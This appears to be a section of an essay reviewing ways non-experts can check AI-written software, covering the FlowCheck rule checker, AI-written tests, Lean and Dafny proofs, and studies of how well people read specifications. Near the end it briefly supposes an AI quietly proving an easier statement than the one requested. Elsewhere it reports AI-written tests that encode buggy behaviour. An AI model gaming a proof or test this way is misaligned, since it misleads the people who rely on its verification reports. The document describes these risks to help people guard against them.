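Vir and colleagues built FlowCheck to do this for web apps. The owner opens the app and fills in a template that reads "When I take [action], these update: [component]". To fill the gaps, the owner clicks the Apply button and then the cart total. FlowCheck turns the clicks into a rule in its own notation:

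P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

Here *A* stands for an action, *w* for writing a value and *r* for reading one. The rule means that whenever a customer clicks Apply, the app must write a new total that depends on the promotional code. The tool accepts only 1 (always) or 0 (never) for *P*, even though *P* looks like a probability.

FlowCheck then finds the code that runs when someone clicks the button and searches it with CodeQL, a program that turns code into a searchable database. It looks for a route through the code that writes a total, checks that every other route does too, and traces where the value comes from. In the broken app, the code writes only the success message, so the rule fails. FlowCheck never runs the app, and it always gives the same result for the same code and rules.

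Even this small rule has a flaw. It requires a new total on every route, but the total should stay the same if a customer types an invalid code. By the paper's definitions, the app would still fail after someone restored the missing lines. The owner could use the notation to add a condition, but would first have to realise that "always" was too strict.

The rule is also too loose. FlowCheck traces where a value comes from but not what the code does to it, so an app that took 80% off instead of 20% could pass.

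### How well FlowCheck works

FlowCheck's rules can fully express 11 of the 23 failures that Vir and colleagues found in AI-made apps. Some of the others involved dragging or swiping, which is hard to check without running the app.

To test the tool, they had Claude Code build four more apps, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app, then guided an AI agent to break about half of them. FlowCheck found all 30 violations and raised no false alarms. Three language models also looked for bugs in the same code. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed of three prompts, found 26 of the 30.

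This comparison heavily favours FlowCheck, because the planted errors broke rules that FlowCheck had and the models didn't. The perfect score shows that the tool checked its rules correctly on these apps. In practice, the number of errors it finds would also depend on which rules people write. If the rules can express 11 of 23 failures, and an owner thinks of 60% of the rules needed, FlowCheck would catch about 29% of the failures.

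Nobody has yet tested FlowCheck with non-programmers, though Vir and colleagues plan to. FlowCheck also can't fully check apps that use React or Vue, two common web frameworks.

The models' mistakes show why a stated requirement helps. Some models noticed a planted bug but reasoned that it wasn't one. In the shopping app, for example, a favourites button did nothing for one type of customer. One model decided this was intentional, which is a reasonable guess when no stated requirement rules it out.

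AI models can also write the rules. When Vir and colleagues asked them to do this for the shopping app, Claude found six of the app's seven bugs instead of five, DeepSeek found five instead of three, and Gemini found four instead of three. But more than half of Claude's rules were invalid, mostly because of small errors in names or notation. The owner would also have to read dozens of rules to decide whether they were the right ones.

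### Tests written by the AI that wrote the code

Ordinary software tests can be just as readable. One test might put $50 of goods in the cart, apply the code for 20% off, and expect a total of $40. Somebody has to supply the $40, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. If the AI writes the test after writing the code, it may take the expected result from the code. It could also write a test that only checks for the message "Discount applied!", and the broken app would pass.

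Researchers have found this problem repeatedly. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a major reason is that the model mistakes the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour and writes a test that requires it.

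*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests exposed the bug, by failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one. The share of bugs caught may be higher, because one good test is enough to reveal a bug and most tests are unrelated to it. But the models also wrote many tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. These are worse than no test, since they would flag the correct fix as an error.

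Telling the AI what the code should do helps it write tests, but those tests can still miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), AI-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

A non-expert can reduce the problem by asking for the tests before the code, or by asking for them in a new chat that contains the request but not the code. They can then check the expected results, which takes a few minutes for ten lines like "$50 of goods, 20% off, total $40". But this can't correct a mistake in the request itself. If the owner forgot to exclude limited-edition goods, the code and the tests will both discount them.

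### Proofs that nobody has to read

A formal proof covers every input that its statement allows, not only the particular inputs that a test tries. Suppose the owner wants to be sure that a 20% discount never raises the price. If the old total is *t*, the new one is 0.8*t*, and 0.8*t* ≤ *t* whenever *t* is zero or more. This argument covers every possible cart, which no number of tests could do.

The proof also applies only if the total, *t*, isn't negative. If a customer returns more than they buy, the shop might owe them $10, making *t* −$10. The discount changes this to −$8, so the customer loses $2. The proof is still correct, but someone told only that the discount code was "proved correct" wouldn't know that it doesn't cover this customer.

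Real proofs about software are too long to read. An AI writes them in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Such a proof is a certificate in Fok and Weld's sense. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again.

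The clearest example comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, ran to 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it. Claude's version has about 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line per second without a break.

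Readers can accept the result without reading them, but they do need to know that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the sentence above, and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. The project compared its statement with the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, leaves no steps unfinished, and also passed a second, independent checker. This case is unusually easy because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

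### What the software proofs cover

Statements about software are usually harder to read. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years.

Programmers had already written fuzz tests, small programs that feed unusual inputs to parts of each library to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. This is much narrower than proving that the libraries are free of bugs, which a reader might assume Claude had done. The proofs also assume a particular type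 of processor (RISC-V), a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

These guarantees are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a library that turned every photo upside down could still meet them, as long as none of its internal checks tested the photo's orientation. A non-expert can understand that limit once someone explains it, but may not be able to judge whether the model of Linux is accurate.

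Errors can also occur in parts of a system that the proof leaves out. The blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a bug in a cryptographic system whose makers had announced a project to verify its core components. The verification had established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

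### When "verified" means very little

A proof checker can accept a program even if no one has stated what the program should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs to solve short exercises, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to the separate specification.

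The 1.9% figure makes the method sound worse than it is. Another 3.4% of the accepted programs had statements that didn't refer to the specification but may still have been meaningful. The method also never required the model to prove that the results were right. It supplied example tests, which Dafny assumed were true during the proof, so "99.1% verified" doesn't mean "99.1% correct".

Even a program with a proper link to its specification can be wrong, because the specification may be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, the checker will accept the proof for a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

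Their own system requires every program to refer to its specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs in one set of exercises and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Weak or mistaken specifications probably caused many of these failures, though faulty tests or tool problems could also have contributed.

### Can people tell when a specification is wrong?

The main objection to this approach is that a non-expert who can't find errors in the code may not find them in the specification either. The best evidence is from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). Its 62 participants, most of whom weren't familiar with formal specifications, looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid and read a set of rules for a robot's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win.

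Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them unread would have scored about 50%. When the rules allowed the robot to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

People who knew more about formal specifications did better, but the relation was modest. Each case used mathematical symbols, English text or a decision tree, and the format made no detectable difference. Participants could presumably understand an English rule such as "stay out of this area until you have the flag", but they had difficulty thinking of a plan that obeyed all the rules and still lost. The shop owner similarly has to think of a customer who types an invalid code.

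Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

Experts make mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI systems examine 161 specifications that people had written for short programming tasks. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of them, and the people behind the collection accepted every finding. This gives little reason to expect non-experts to do better, but it also shows that AI can help to check specifications. The AI systems had a plain-English description of each task to compare with the formal version, so they couldn't have found a requirement that the description left out.

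Letting an AI write the specification from the finished code repeats the problem with AI-written tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications from a description of a task and a program that might not do it correctly. A good specification should make an incorrect program fail, but some of the 903 incorrect programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the error or because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into it. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve this. In an earlier test on large Java projects, AI-written statements about what a function should return caught one in eight real bugs, according to *Intent Formalization* (2026).

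### Making specifications easier to check

FlowCheck's rules are much simpler than those in the capture-the-flag experiment because each concerns a single action and things the user can see. Some evidence suggests that this simplicity helps. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used templates to ask formal questions about how a simulated car behaved. They generally wrote the questions and understood the results well, but some didn't understand the extra conditions and ignored them. An owner could make the same mistake with a discount rule that applies only to valid codes.

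Plain-language explanations may help people notice gaps. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners, mostly software developers, read requirements that a program had derived from regulations. They identified concerns in 40.0% of cases before seeing an explanation and 59.2% afterwards. Some of the increase may have come from looking at the requirements a second time. The practitioners also became more confident in acting on the requirements, which would be a drawback if the explanations were wrong.

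Examples may work better than explanations, because they spare people some of the thinking they found hard in the capture-the-flag experiment. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check that runs a specification on outputs already known to be right or wrong. A specification that accepts a wrong output is too weak. An AI could do something similar for a non-expert by inventing an app that obeys all the owner's rules but behaves strangely. It might report that "an app that takes 80% off would pass". The owner would see that a rule was missing without having to think of the case. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps non-experts catch more errors.

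It also helps to keep the part that people must read short and separate. In *Updates*, the programmer gasstationmanager (2026) recommends putting only the statements to be proved in one folder and using tools to confirm that the AI's proofs match them. Otherwise an AI could prove something easier without anyone noticing. The cryptography company Succinct tried a similar project, described in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. People put more effort into preparing the definitions and statements than into the proofs, and they spent most of that time rewriting Claude's definitions until a human could read them.

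### Reports and open-ended designs

A program can confirm that a quotation in a report appears in the source, that the figures in a table add up, and that the same number doesn't change between pages. It can't use rules like these to check whether the report is fair or has left out the most important study. To write a rule about the missing study, the reader would have to know that it existed. Whether a source supports a claim depends on what both mean, so checkers have to use a language model's judgment, which can be wrong, instead of a proof.

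Automatic checks can cover only part of an engineering design. For the cabin's solar power system, a program could easily confirm that the battery and inverter use the same voltage. It could also check every combination of appliances for an overloaded circuit, which would take a person far too long. But these checks would rely on the figures given for each part, so they wouldn't detect that a manufacturer had overstated the battery's capacity. Someone would also have to ask the family how many days without power they are willing to accept in January, and a non-expert may not realize that this is a choice until the power runs out.

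People discover many requirements of this kind only when they see or use the result. The shop owner may not think about limited-edition goods until a customer buys one at a discount. It's too late to prevent that mistake, but the owner can then write a rule that covers those goods, and a program can check it after every later change to the app. This would be useful with AI coding tools, which dropped earlier requirements in several of the apps that Vir and colleagues studied. An owner who asks for a shop that "feels welcoming" has no rule for a program to check, and has to look at each new version.
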